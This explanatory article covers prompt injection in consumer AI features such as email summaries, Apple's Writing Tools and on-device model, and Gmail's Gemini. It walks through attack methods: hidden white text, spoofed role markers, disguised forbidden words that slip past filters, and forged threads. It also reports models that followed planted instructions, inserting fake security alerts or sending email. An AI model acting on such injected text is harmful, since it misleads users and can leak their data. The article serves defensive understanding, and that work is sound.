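# Prompt injection in consumer AI applications

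## What is prompt injection, and which everyday features does it affect?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. Someone puts an instruction in text that the model is only supposed to process, such as an email it has been asked to summarize, and the model follows it. The user may then read something false in the summary, and the harm can be greater if the software can also send messages or open web pages. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

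### One model behind many buttons

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The context is the whole sequence of tokens the model receives before it answers. People call these models foundation models because companies train each one on broad data and then reuse it in many applications.

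A foundation model has no built-in "summarise" function, so a developer creates one by placing a few lines of ordinary English before the user's material. These standing instructions are called the system prompt, and users rarely see them. In August 2024, a Reddit user found what looked like the system prompts for several Apple Intelligence features in the files of a test version of macOS 15.1. Android Authority reported that the features shared one model but each had its own hidden prompt. According to heise's *AI*, a German news report on the files, the prompt for suggested replies in Apple Mail described the model as a helpful mail assistant. Apple instructed it to list the questions in an incoming message, in no more than eight words each, with two-word answers that the user could tap. MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* (2024) reported that Apple also used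 the prompts to discourage the model from inventing facts.

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) had assumed that Apple trained a specialised version of its model for jobs like summarising. The files discussed in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* suggested that Apple used plain written instructions, though Willison added that it might be combining them with small tuned add-ons. The template for rewriting a mail reply opened with a role marker, a special token that labels the text after it as system text, user text, the assistant's own answers or tool output.

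Anyone who writes an app for Apple devices can now build a feature the same way. In Apple's sample code, two sentences of instruction make the general model suggest related topics, so a user who enters a phrase about baking bread gets a list of topics instead of a recipe. The developer's sentences go into a slot named "instructions", and the user's phrase goes into another named "prompt". According to Apple's *Prompt* documentation, the prompt may contain words from the developer, the app's user or an outside source. Apple tells developers to keep untrusted text out of the instructions, because the model has typically learned to obey the instructions over any commands in the prompt. Text is untrusted here if its author has no right to instruct the model. OpenAI has a similar ranking, called the Chain of Command, which assigns a level of authority to each instruction from OpenAI, developers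 or users and uses those levels to settle conflicts.

The word "typically" matters in Apple's advice because both slots end up in one sequence of tokens, and the ranking between them is only a tendency the model acquired in training. When someone presses "Summarise" on an email, the application writes a system marker and the developer's few lines, then a user marker, the request and the entire body of the email, and finally a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from this text, most of which a stranger may have written.

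The same arrangement sits behind a good many familiar features, and what differs between them is mostly who gets to write the material.

| Feature | What the developer's lines ask for | Who can write the text the model works on |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise an email, page or document | A short version | The sender, the page's owner, anyone who can edit the document |
| Suggest a reply | Questions in the message, with brief answers | The sender |
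| Rewrite or translate | The same content in another tone or language | The user, and the author of any passage the user pasted in |
| Answer a search | An answer drawn from retrieved pages | Anyone whose page the search returns |
| Handle mail or browse on the user's behalf | A finished task | Anyone who can email the user or post on a page the model opens |

The last row describes an agent: a model that can call tools and take actions as well as write text.

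### Where the name comes from

The company Preamble made the first known report of prompt injection privately to OpenAI. It wrote on 3 May 2022 about a weakness in GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) credits Jon Cefalu with the report and Riley Goodside with making the problem public that September.

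In Goodside's demonstrations, the prompt asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore that task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's instructions, saying that the text might contain tricks and that the model must translate it regardless, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

A day after the first of these posts, Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and explained why it was more than a curiosity. Businesses were already selling software built on GPT-3 that joined a fixed instruction and the customer's text into a single string. Willison showed that a customer could also make a translation service print its hidden instructions, which some companies regarded as a trade secret. In *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, Willison later credited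 Goodside with the discovery and claimed credit only for the name.

In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, tested short handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's own page of examples. They distinguished goal hijacking, where the attacker makes the model print a chosen sentence, from prompt leaking, where the attacker extracts the developer's instructions. They measured the attack success rate, which in general means the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, or the share of test scenarios in which it does so within a stated number of attempts. Goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time when the chosen sentence was hostile and 70% when it was harmless. Prompt leaking succeeded 23.6% of the time. Goal hijacking worked in only 13.8% of attempts on the smallest version of GPT-3 tested, far less often than on the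 most capable one, so using a more capable model did not in itself protect against attacks.

Those percentages date from 2022 and describe a model that is long out of date. Developers have since trained their models specifically to resist injected instructions, but in October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, still called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" in a statement that Willison reproduced.

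### When somebody else writes the text

All of these early cases were direct injection, in which the attacker is the user and types or pastes the instruction. It can embarrass the developer or expose the system prompt, but it rarely lets the attacker reach other users.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which the user is not the attacker. Applications had begun to fetch web pages and read mail for their users, so an attacker could plant text where the model would later find it, without touching the application. They named this indirect injection and demonstrated it against Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and against code-completion tools and test applications of their own. They also found that instructions on a web page affected the chatbot in the browser's sidebar even when a person reading the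 page could not see them, which bears directly on summary buttons.

Greshake and colleagues sorted the routes by how the injected text arrives. It can sit on a web page or in a code repository until a search retrieves it, or the attacker can send it, most simply by email. Users can also introduce it themselves when they copy a passage from a website and paste it into a chatbot without noticing the injected instructions. This last case resembles direct injection because the user delivers the text, but an outsider wrote it and the user is the one harmed. Greshake and colleagues treat it as indirect injection, which is sensible if the aim is to work out who needs protecting.

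A threat model is a defender's set of assumptions about an attacker. For indirect injection, it has three parties: the attacker who writes the text, the user who gives the assistant a task that involves reading it, and the person harmed, who is often the user. The attacker needs no password, no access to the victim's device and very little knowledge of the model, only a way to get text into the material it reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples. In the first, a user asks an assistant to compare apartments, and text in a landlord's listing makes the assistant recommend that apartment regardless of the user's preferences. In the second, a user asks an agent to deal with the overnight email, and one of the messages gets it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means moving a user's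 private data to an outsider.

Prompt injection can harm people who don't use the AI application themselves. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter gets a bad shortlist, and the other applicants are not considered fairly.

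How much an attacker can gain depends on what the application can do. A hijacked translator with no tools or access to private data can produce a silly translation, which Willison considers close to harmless. The same weakness is more serious in an assistant that can search a mailbox and send messages. Apple's guidance to developers on this risk includes *Secure your app*, a 2026 training session that lists data exfiltration and unintended actions among the threats to evaluate.

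Prompt injection can also happen without an attacker. In June 2024 a developer built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of one of Willison's software projects. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a gerbil. The documentation contained a sample prompt for making a model play a gerbil. The search step had retrieved that passage, and the model had followed it. Speech features have shown the same fault. Jeff Harris of OpenAI said in 2025 that an earlier audio model, when told to read aloud a question about the capital of Italy, would often speak the answer instead. OpenAI had trained the newer model to stick to the script, and Harris expected such lapses to be rare but still possible.

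### Injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a chatbot to produce output that its maker has forbidden. Willison distinguished the two in March 2024. Jailbreaking attacks the model's safety training, while prompt injection attacks an application and works only if that application combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text.

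Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in practice. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user can sometimes jailbreak the product by injection, and jailbreaking techniques can help an injected instruction get past a defence. Pillar Security points out that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. OpenAI's description of prompt injection is narrower than Willison's. It covers only cases where a third party misleads the model, which excludes direct injection.

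The difference between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters to anyone buying protection. A jailbreak is usually a request for something recognisably bad, but an injected instruction may be for an ordinary office task, such as forwarding the latest sales figures, and the only thing wrong with it is who wrote it. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks could miss that instruction.

### The comparison with SQL injection

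Willison chose the word "injection" because of an older flaw, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A careless website builds a command by inserting a visitor's input, such as a username, directly into its text. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then make the database return its records or delete a table. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the username separately, so the database treats the username as a value and never as part of the command.

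In 2022 Willison hoped that language models could have an equivalent of the parameterised query, with one input for instructions and another for data. But one version of GPT-3 already took an instruction and an input in separate fields, and injected text in the input field still worked. Goodside tried the equivalent of putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, and another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, found a way past that. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that a true counterpart to the parameterised query was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build on current model designs.

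The NCSC had once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In the December 2025 article, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous. The two flaws look alike because in both cases the application mixes commands with somebody else's text. But a database handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", as David C puts it. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, or mark which part of the context is data, but the model still has no built-in distinction between the two. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as programmers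 can eliminate SQL injection. He infers this from how present models work, and a different design could prove him wrong, but Willison had reached much the same view from a developer's perspective two and a half years earlier.

David C proposes another comparison, the confused deputy, an established term for a component that is tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. A stranger might similarly talk a clerk into opening a file that only the clerk may open. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for the models sometimes being fooled.

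A developer who compares prompt injection to SQL injection looks for a patch, while one who thinks of the model as a confusable deputy starts by restricting what it has permission to do, using ordinary code that no wording can change. Many products offer a guardrail, a filter or rule outside the model that checks its input or output. David C grants that guardrails can lower the risk but advises buyers to distrust any that promise to stop injection altogether. A filter that blocks known phrases is especially weak against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, because the same request can be worded in endless ways.

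The history of SQL injection also explains the article's urgency. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when a large share of websites used databases and few owners had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to bring in safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies add language models to most of their software, with no equivalent of the parameterised query to stop it. According to the article, a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after careful design.

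## How does text in an email or note take over its own summary or rewrite?

A summary feature extracts an email's text, assembles it with the developer's instructions, has the model generate a summary, and displays the result. An injected instruction goes through all four stages along with the rest of the email. Even when extraction, assembly and display work as the developer intended, the model can still generate the summary an attacker wanted.

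### A club notice with two fees

Suppose a rowing club emails its members that the annual fee is £40, that it is due on 1 May, and that the boathouse will close for repairs in the last week of April. Someone who can edit the club's email template has used white text on the white background to add an instruction that any program summarising the email should give the fee as £90. A member opens the email, notices nothing unusual and presses "Summarise".

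| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The code of the email: the notice, the extra sentence, and a styling rule that colours the sentence white | Plain text that includes the extra sentence, without the colour |
| Assembly | That text and the developer's instructions | One sequence of tokens with the extra sentence in the middle of the notice |
| Generation | The whole sequence | A short summary that gives the fee as £90 |
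| Display | The summary | A panel in the mail app, above an email that still gives the fee as £40 |

The extraction step keeps the extra sentence because it collects the words and discards the formatting. Without its colour, the sentence is as readable as the one about the boathouse.

The application combines the notice with the few lines the developer wrote. Even if the application has a separate slot for each, both go into the same context, along with any tools and the model's own replies, according to Apple's developer reference page *Instructions*.

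The outcome is uncertain only when the model generates its output. It might ignore the extra sentence, report that the notice contains an odd request, or follow it. Training makes some of these outcomes more likely than others but doesn't rule any of them out.

If the model follows the sentence, the error is harder to spot at the display stage because the application shows the summary in its own panel and typeface. The false fee then looks like the mail program's interpretation of the notice. A member who also read the email would catch the mistake, but people press "Summarise" to avoid reading it.

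A rewriting tool goes through the same stages. Its input is a note the user selected, which may include text copied from elsewhere. If the output replaces the note, the user no longer sees the original to compare with it.

### Why invisible text survives extraction

An HTML email or web page contains text and styling rules for its colour, size and position, which a browser applies to draw what the reader sees. The rules can make text invisible by giving it the same colour as the background or by hiding the block that contains it, but the text is still in the file.

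*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) reported that hidden text got through every extractor tried, because an extractor keeps a page's text but discards the styling that hid some of it.

In Saxton's test, the model did not receive comments that programmers had left in the HTML or written descriptions attached to images, neither of which counts as running text. An application that sends the model the raw HTML would include both, so what a model receives depends on how the developer built the first stage.

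PDF files have a similar gap between what people see and what software reads. Howard (2026) explains in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* that a PDF can hold both instructions for drawing the page and machine-readable text that software extracts separately. That text layer lets people search a document, copy a passage or use assistive technology, but it isn't guaranteed to match the visible page.

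Stripping out all invisible text would also remove text hidden for ordinary reasons, such as a website menu that appears only when someone opens it. And it wouldn't remove instructions in plain view, which an attacker can use if the user is likely to read only the summary.

### A council page and an algebra quiz

Two small experiments from the autumn of 2026 show what effect planted text has in practice. Saxton published a fake council web page about bin collections, which gave a subscription price of £52, and planted six instructions in it for any AI assistant that read the page. Five were hidden and one was a visible note. The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell Saxton that the subscription was free.

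Four of the six instructions, including the one about the price, reached the model as ordinary page text. The other two were in a comment and an image description. On 15 September Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like the system's scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time, the assistant gave the correct price and collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. Saxton then checked the system and found no new file, task or agent and no sent mail.

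The extraction result is as solid as a test of one page can be, because it follows from how extractors work. The refusals are weaker evidence, because Saxton tested one page, by three routes, on a home-built system. Saxton also expects the next hostile page to use different wording, and so relies on restrictions outside the model rather than on the model's refusals.

For an experiment, Howard made two PDFs of a school algebra quiz with five problems and an optional challenge. The PDFs looked the same on the page, which Howard checked by comparing the rendered pages. The second PDF had extra material in its text layer, including a sixth problem, a quadratic equation with the roots 3 and 8. It also had hidden requests aimed at AI systems, such as one to identify their provider and version and another involving a cryptographic signature. Howard gave each PDF to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's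 Codex, in a fresh session each time, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

On the ordinary quiz, both assistants solved only the printed problems. On the altered quiz, both also solved the sixth problem correctly. Neither complied with the signing request or visibly answered the request about its identity, and both kept the questions in their printed order although the text layer reversed two of them. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the page. Codex noted this too, and added that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions.

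One could defend the assistants because the user had asked for complete answers to a file, the file contained six problems, and both assistants disclosed on their answer sheets where the sixth came from. Howard is concerned that a stranger's text still enlarged the task. The assistants rejected the requests that looked like commands to an AI but accepted the one that looked like schoolwork. Howard ran each assistant once on each quiz and could not control how either one processed the PDF, so these four answer sheets cannot establish a failure rate.

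### The fake warning in Gmail

In July 2025 a researcher made a Gmail summary end with a false security alert. Figueroa (2025) published the finding in *Phishing For Gemini* on 10 July for 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI products. The summaries are generated by Gemini, Google's AI model, which is built into Gmail and the other Workspace office apps.

A test email contained an instruction in its HTML, styled so that Gmail didn't display it. The recipient saw an ordinary message with some blank space, but Gemini received the hidden text too. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini included a warning that their Gmail password had been compromised and a phone number to call. In a real attack, the person answering could have asked for the password. The email needed no link or attachment, so it lacked two of the usual signs of phishing.

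Figueroa gave three reasons why the attack worked. The first was indirect injection, in which a stranger's hidden text became part of the model's prompt. The second was that defences concentrated on the text a user could see, while the model received the raw HTML. Figueroa also argued that Gemini gave the hidden text higher priority because its wording imitated an administrator's. The demonstration shows fairly directly that hidden text reached the model and changed the summary. But the claim about priority is an outsider's account of a closed system, and Figueroa did not report how often the attack succeeded or whether it would have failed without the administrator-style wording.

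0DIN rated the social impact as moderate because an attacker could send such emails in bulk but still needed the victim to do something. A journalist then reproduced the attack for an Information Age story, republished by Startup Daily, and found that it also worked in the summaries Gmail generates automatically for longer threads, where the victim did not have to press the button. The journalist also got Gemini to include a link to a phishing site.

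According to SC Media's *Gemini for Workspace susceptible to indirect prompt injection, researchers say*, the security firm HiddenLayer had already tested this method in Gmail messages, with instructions written in the same colour as the background. Figueroa acknowledged that researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024 and that Google had published defences, but found that the technique still worked.

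Google replied that it was continually hardening its defences through red-teaming, which means attacking its own models and training them on the results. It also said it was deploying updated safeguards and had not seen attackers actively using this technique, according to *Google AI email summaries can be hacked to hide phishing attacks* (Knutsson, 2025). *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (Android Authority, 2025) reported that Google also pointed to its growing collection of known malicious prompts and to a feature that removes suspicious links from summaries. Removing links alone would not have stopped the original demonstration, which used a phone number.

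Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* reported that training on hostile examples had significantly improved the resistance of Gemini 2.5 models. A Google help page now tells users that Gemini may warn them about risky content, leave the malicious part out of its answer or decline to summarise at all. In a later article on Workspace, Google said indirect injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". None of these replies gives a date on which Google closed this route.

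In March 2026, *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Permiso had used text in emails to insert phishing-style alerts into Microsoft Copilot's summaries. By October, criminals were hiding instructions for AI assistants in real phishing emails, according to Barracuda, a security company whose findings were reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

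### Wrong figures in an email summary

A careful reader might question a password warning at the end of an email summary, but a wrong amount in an invoice summary is much harder to notice. ClawBeat's *Hidden Prompts Trick AI Into False Email Summaries* (2026) condenses a story from the news site Dark Reading, published on 25 August 2026, about hidden prompts that produce false email summaries. The story appears to be based on an experiment at X-Labs, the research team of the security company Forcepoint. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes the experiment, in which Gibney built a summariser for Outlook and measured how a hidden instruction affected its output.

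The summariser was deliberately basic. An add-in read the message, and a script joined its headers and body into one string and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a two-sentence system prompt. Gibney then prepared two versions of an email about an invoice, which looked almost identical in Outlook apart from a little extra white space in one. That version displayed 537 characters to the reader but sent 1,009 to the model. The other 472, nearly half of the total, were injected text that the recipient could not see.

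Gibney decided in advance which facts to look for and ran each email through the summariser ten times. All ten summaries of the clean email gave the right contact and deadline. All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false date and time and an amount more than five times the real one, and omitted the real contact and deadline. None mentioned the hidden text or any contradiction in the email, as the injected text had instructed.

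The ten-out-of-ten result is less conclusive than it sounds. To make the runs as reproducible as possible, Gibney set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero. The ten runs are therefore closer to one result repeated than to ten independent trials. Gibney also tested only one message and one model, left out all the recommended protections, and described the design as the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The experiment combined invisible text with an instruction and did not test either alone.

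Saxton's fake page also contained an instruction to misstate a price, and that instruction also reached the model, but Saxton's assistant reported the correct price and flagged the attempt. An instruction can therefore get through extraction without changing the answer. The two tests differed in their surrounding software, system prompts and the wording of the planted text, so comparing them cannot establish which difference mattered.

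In September 2026, Forcepoint published a follow-up that tested what happens without the hidden text or the command. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* that Gibney's team prepared six emails and presented forged thread content in plain view, below 30 blank lines, or hidden. Security Measures Lab, a Japanese news site, reported that the study had 60 runs and that a forged thread could put a false amount and date into the summary even with no hidden text or instruction to the AI.

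Forcepoint also classes forged content in an email as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term. If an email contains a forged earlier message with a different amount, a summariser that repeats the amount is summarising a forgery, as a hurried person might, rather than following an instruction. Howard's sixth problem is a similar borderline case, because its only instruction was the usual one in a maths exercise. The result for the person relying on the summary is the same as if the AI had followed an injected command, but a filter that looks for commands addressed to an AI would not detect either case.

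The August result did not surprise people in the field. A commentator named Wilson told ReversingLabs that the researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated similar attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024, and that Microsoft had used almost the same email scenario that year to introduce a defence. Gibney contributed a measurement that used a clean email for comparison and criteria fixed in advance.

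### Apple's Rewrite tool

In all of these cases the injected text stayed where the application had put it, within the material to be processed. In 2024 the developer Evan Zhou got text to break out of that position in "Rewrite", one of the Writing Tools in Apple Intelligence, which normally returns a better-worded version of a passage. Zhou tested this on the first beta of macOS 15.1, the same release in which a Reddit user had found Apple's hidden prompts.

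According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence in MacOS 15.1 Beta 1 is vulnerable*, telling the tool to disregard its instructions did not work at first. Zhou then consulted the files from Reddit, which showed Apple's templates and role markers, and typed imitations of the markers into the passage so that part of it passed for a new system prompt. After some experimentation, Zhou got the tool to respond to the passage instead of rewriting it.

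The weakness arose when the system assembled the prompt. Apple had put the user's text in the right place but marked its boundaries with special tokens that a user could reproduce. 9to5Mac's *Prompt injection attack on Apple Intelligence reveals a flaw* explained that these tokens were readable in plain text in the files and that the beta did not filter them out of user input.

This makes Zhou's attack the closest of these cases to SQL injection, and ordinary code can block it. 9to5Mac suggested that Apple filter the markers from user input and stop exposing them in plain text, and expected Apple to do so before the public release. Neither 9to5Mac nor The Decoder reported a response from Apple. Filtering the markers would stop this attack but not the others, since the instructions in Gibney's email did not depend on imitating a marker.

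The demonstration did little harm. Zhou was both attacker and user, which makes it a direct injection, and got only an unintended answer from the tool. The risk would be greater if a user pasted in a passage that someone else had prepared, but Zhou did not test that.

### The attack on Apple's on-device model

By 2025, outside developers could also use the model behind Writing Tools. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a training session for developers, described it as having about 3 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model acquires in training. Large server models have hundreds of billions. Apple's guardrails checked both the model's input and its output. The output check was meant to block harmful text even when a prompt had been crafted to get past the input check.

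Researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, got past both. They published the results in April 2026 in a general article and a technical one. Their attack used an optimised string of text to push the model to carry out a task the attacker chose, and it disguised the forbidden words so that the filters would miss them. According to RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, the attack worked on 76 of 100 random prompts.

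RSAC's *Rotten Apples* built its test from three pools of text: ordinary tasks, such as changing a text to American spelling; offensive or harmful sentences for the model to produce; and paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles. For each trial, the researchers drew one item from each pool, placed the attack inside the Wikipedia paragraph and called Apple's model through the operating system. The trial succeeded if the attack made the model abandon its task and return the chosen sentence without either filter blocking it.

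The test uses Wikipedia paragraphs, so it fairly imitates an app that summarises web pages, where an attacker controls only part of the text. Getting the app to output a sentence the attacker chose is also a real harm if the user trusts the app, because the sentence could be a phishing message. But the researchers used their own prompts, and the published test did not involve taking data from anyone's app.

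RSAC's claims about private data are therefore inferences. In its general article, RSAC suggests that an attacker "might" have been able to reach health records in SmartGym, a fitness app, or family videos edited in another app, VLLO. This would be possible only if the app's developer had given the model access to the data and the attacker had a way to use that access. RSAC is more careful in its technical article, where it states that the damage depends on the data and functions the developer has opened to the model, and on any further defences in the app.

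RSAC also estimated that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were already using apps that could expose the weakness. The researchers counted App Store reviews for the apps that Apple had named, as of September 2025, as using the on-device model. They estimated downloads by assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write a review, then estimated how many of those downloads were recent enough to include the AI features.

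Most of the range comes from the assumption about what share of customers write reviews. An app with 1,000 reviews would have 20,000 downloads if 5% of customers wrote one, and 200,000 if 0.5% did. The estimate also leaves out any app that Apple had not highlighted. RSAC called the calculation rough, and it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate of how many people were potentially exposed. RSAC had seen no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside its own research.

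RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple hardened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026. It also reviewed RSAC's technical article before publication. According to heise's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence*, Apple reportedly also changed the servers that run its larger models. RSAC advised users to upgrade, but neither of its articles gives the attack's success rate against the hardened versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

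heise put the main problem down to the small local models, which people in the field generally consider easier to attack. That may be right, but RSAC's articles give a success rate for only one model and so cannot support a comparison. Perez and Ribeiro's results from 2022 pointed the other way, since the smallest version of GPT-3 was much harder to hijack than the most capable one. A small model may be too weak to resist an injected instruction, or too weak to carry it out.

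### What Apple tells developers

Apple's 2025 training session already included its rule that untrusted text must stay out of the instructions. The session also ranked ways of handling what a user types. Passing the user's words straight to the model is the most flexible and the riskiest. Combining them with the developer's own prompt is safer, and having the user choose from a fixed list of prompts is safer still. Apple's staff admitted that even carefully written safety instructions were not "bulletproof" and recommended several layers of protection.

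This advice mainly concerned users who type something that leads to a harmful or unhelpful reply. A summary feature can easily follow the safest version of it and still be open to attack. Its "Summarise" button sends a fixed prompt and the user types nothing, but the email comes from a stranger. Separating instructions from user content tells the model which text should take priority, but in RSAC's test the attack usually succeeded even though it was inside the material the model was supposed to process, where untrusted text belongs.

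By June 2026 Apple was directly addressing attacks by outsiders. In the training session on securing apps, Apple called the prevention of indirect injection "an active research area" and advised developers to assess how exposed their app was and then reduce the risk. The session explicitly excluded ways to bypass a model's guardrails, the subject of RSAC's report, and concentrated on apps in which the model can also take actions.

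Apple's example was a fictional social network for tea drinkers, with a feature that plans a party. The model reads the user's calendar and a feed of friends' posts. Apple told developers to treat both as untrusted, because anyone can send the user an invitation and any friend can post. A calendar event could contain an instruction to delete the user's data. Apple distinguished between an attacker who changes the details of an action, such as the recipient of a message, and one who changes the action itself. In the second case, a request to summarise an email could end with the model opening a malicious web page.

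Apple recommended labeling untrusted text before the model reads it, but called this a probabilistic measure because an attacker can write text that counteracts the label. In Apple's framework, a label added this way applies only to the current call to the model, so the developer has to add it again for the next one. As a more reliable baseline, Apple pointed developers to checks in ordinary code, such as asking the user to confirm an action before the app carries it out.

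One of Apple's examples involves a kitchen timer. Setting a timer is harmless in itself, but the model can give it a text label, and an injected instruction could make the model write a further instruction there. When the user later asks for a list of timers, the app would place the attacker's words in a new context, long after the original message had gone.

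## Why do language models follow instructions they find in data?

An injected sentence can change a summary even when the software around the model works as intended. This happens because of how language models take in text and what their training rewards.

### One sequence of tokens

A model first replaces every token in its context with an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that stands for that token. The word "send" has the same embedding in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's email. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages from a chat dataset, using the tokenizers of three model families. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages.

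The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, where components called attention heads move information between positions. At the position where the next word will appear, a head gives each token so far a weight and adds up the tokens' contributions in proportion to those weights, which sum to 1. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its weight to the developer's instructions and 0.3 to an email. Its output is one list of numbers that mixes the two, and the later layers work from that mixture. If every head gave the email a weight of zero, the model couldn't summarise it.

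The model also receives each token's position, so it can learn that text near the start usually comes from the developer. But the position doesn't encode who wrote the token.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier compares this arrangement to the old telephone network. In the 1970s, the commands that controlled a phone switch travelled along the same path as callers' voices, a weakness that John Draper exploited, according to Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*. The remedy was SS7, a system that sent the commands on a separate channel and became a standard in the 1980s. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that callers could then no longer affect the switch by whistling.

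### Role markers are only a convention

Role markers began as a formatting trick, although they look like a separation between instructions and data. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) recount in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that an early model asked for the sum of one and one might continue with another arithmetic question instead of an answer. Users therefore laid out their prompts like a script, with a line labelled for the user and an empty one labelled for the assistant, so that an answer became the likely continuation. Developers later replaced these labels with special tokens that the application inserts, and added more roles as needed, including ones for tool output and the model's own reasoning.

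Language models have no enforced separation between instructions and data. A modern processor can mark a region of memory as non-executable, and the hardware will not run anything stored there. The role marker for tool output, by contrast, is another token in the sequence, and it affects the answer only because the model was trained on text that used it in a certain way. The model can therefore follow instructions in text that even a genuine marker labels as data. Schneier and Barath Raghavan write in an essay quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges".

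### Training rewards following requests

A model that has only learned to continue text is a poor assistant. Developers make it useful through instruction tuning, in which they show it many requests with good responses and adjust its parameters to make such responses more likely. One public instruction-tuning dataset has about 51,800 examples, each with an instruction, material to apply it to and a sample answer.

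Chatbot users can put an instruction anywhere in a message. They might paste three paragraphs and write the question at the end or between them, and they expect an answer either way. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) traces models' failure to separate the two partly to this history of chatbot use. Learning to respond to requests in all these places does little to teach a model that a request in the middle of an email is different.

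A simulated email client built on Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, illustrates the problem. The system prompt told the model to summarise the emails and never to answer requests found in them. One email was a friendly message from a colleague about a team event, which asked the recipient to send back a confirmation. This was an ordinary request meant for a human reader, not an attack, but the model called the function that sends email and confirmed.

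In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security), Schneier and Raghavan add that developers train models to be pleasing and to give an answer instead of expressing doubt. Both habits make a model more likely to go along with a request. They treat these as training choices that developers could change, but acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the problem comes from training rather than design.

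### Why "ignore all instructions in data" fails as a rule

Many useful tasks depend on instructions in a document. A model that followed only the developer and the user, and ignored every instruction in the material, could write a plain summary but would fail at these tasks. Someone who asks an assistant to answer the questions in an email wants it to act on them, and a programmer who asks an agent to install software wants it to follow the installation guide. In Howard's algebra quiz, both assistants were right to solve the five printed problems, even though the instruction to solve them came from the file.

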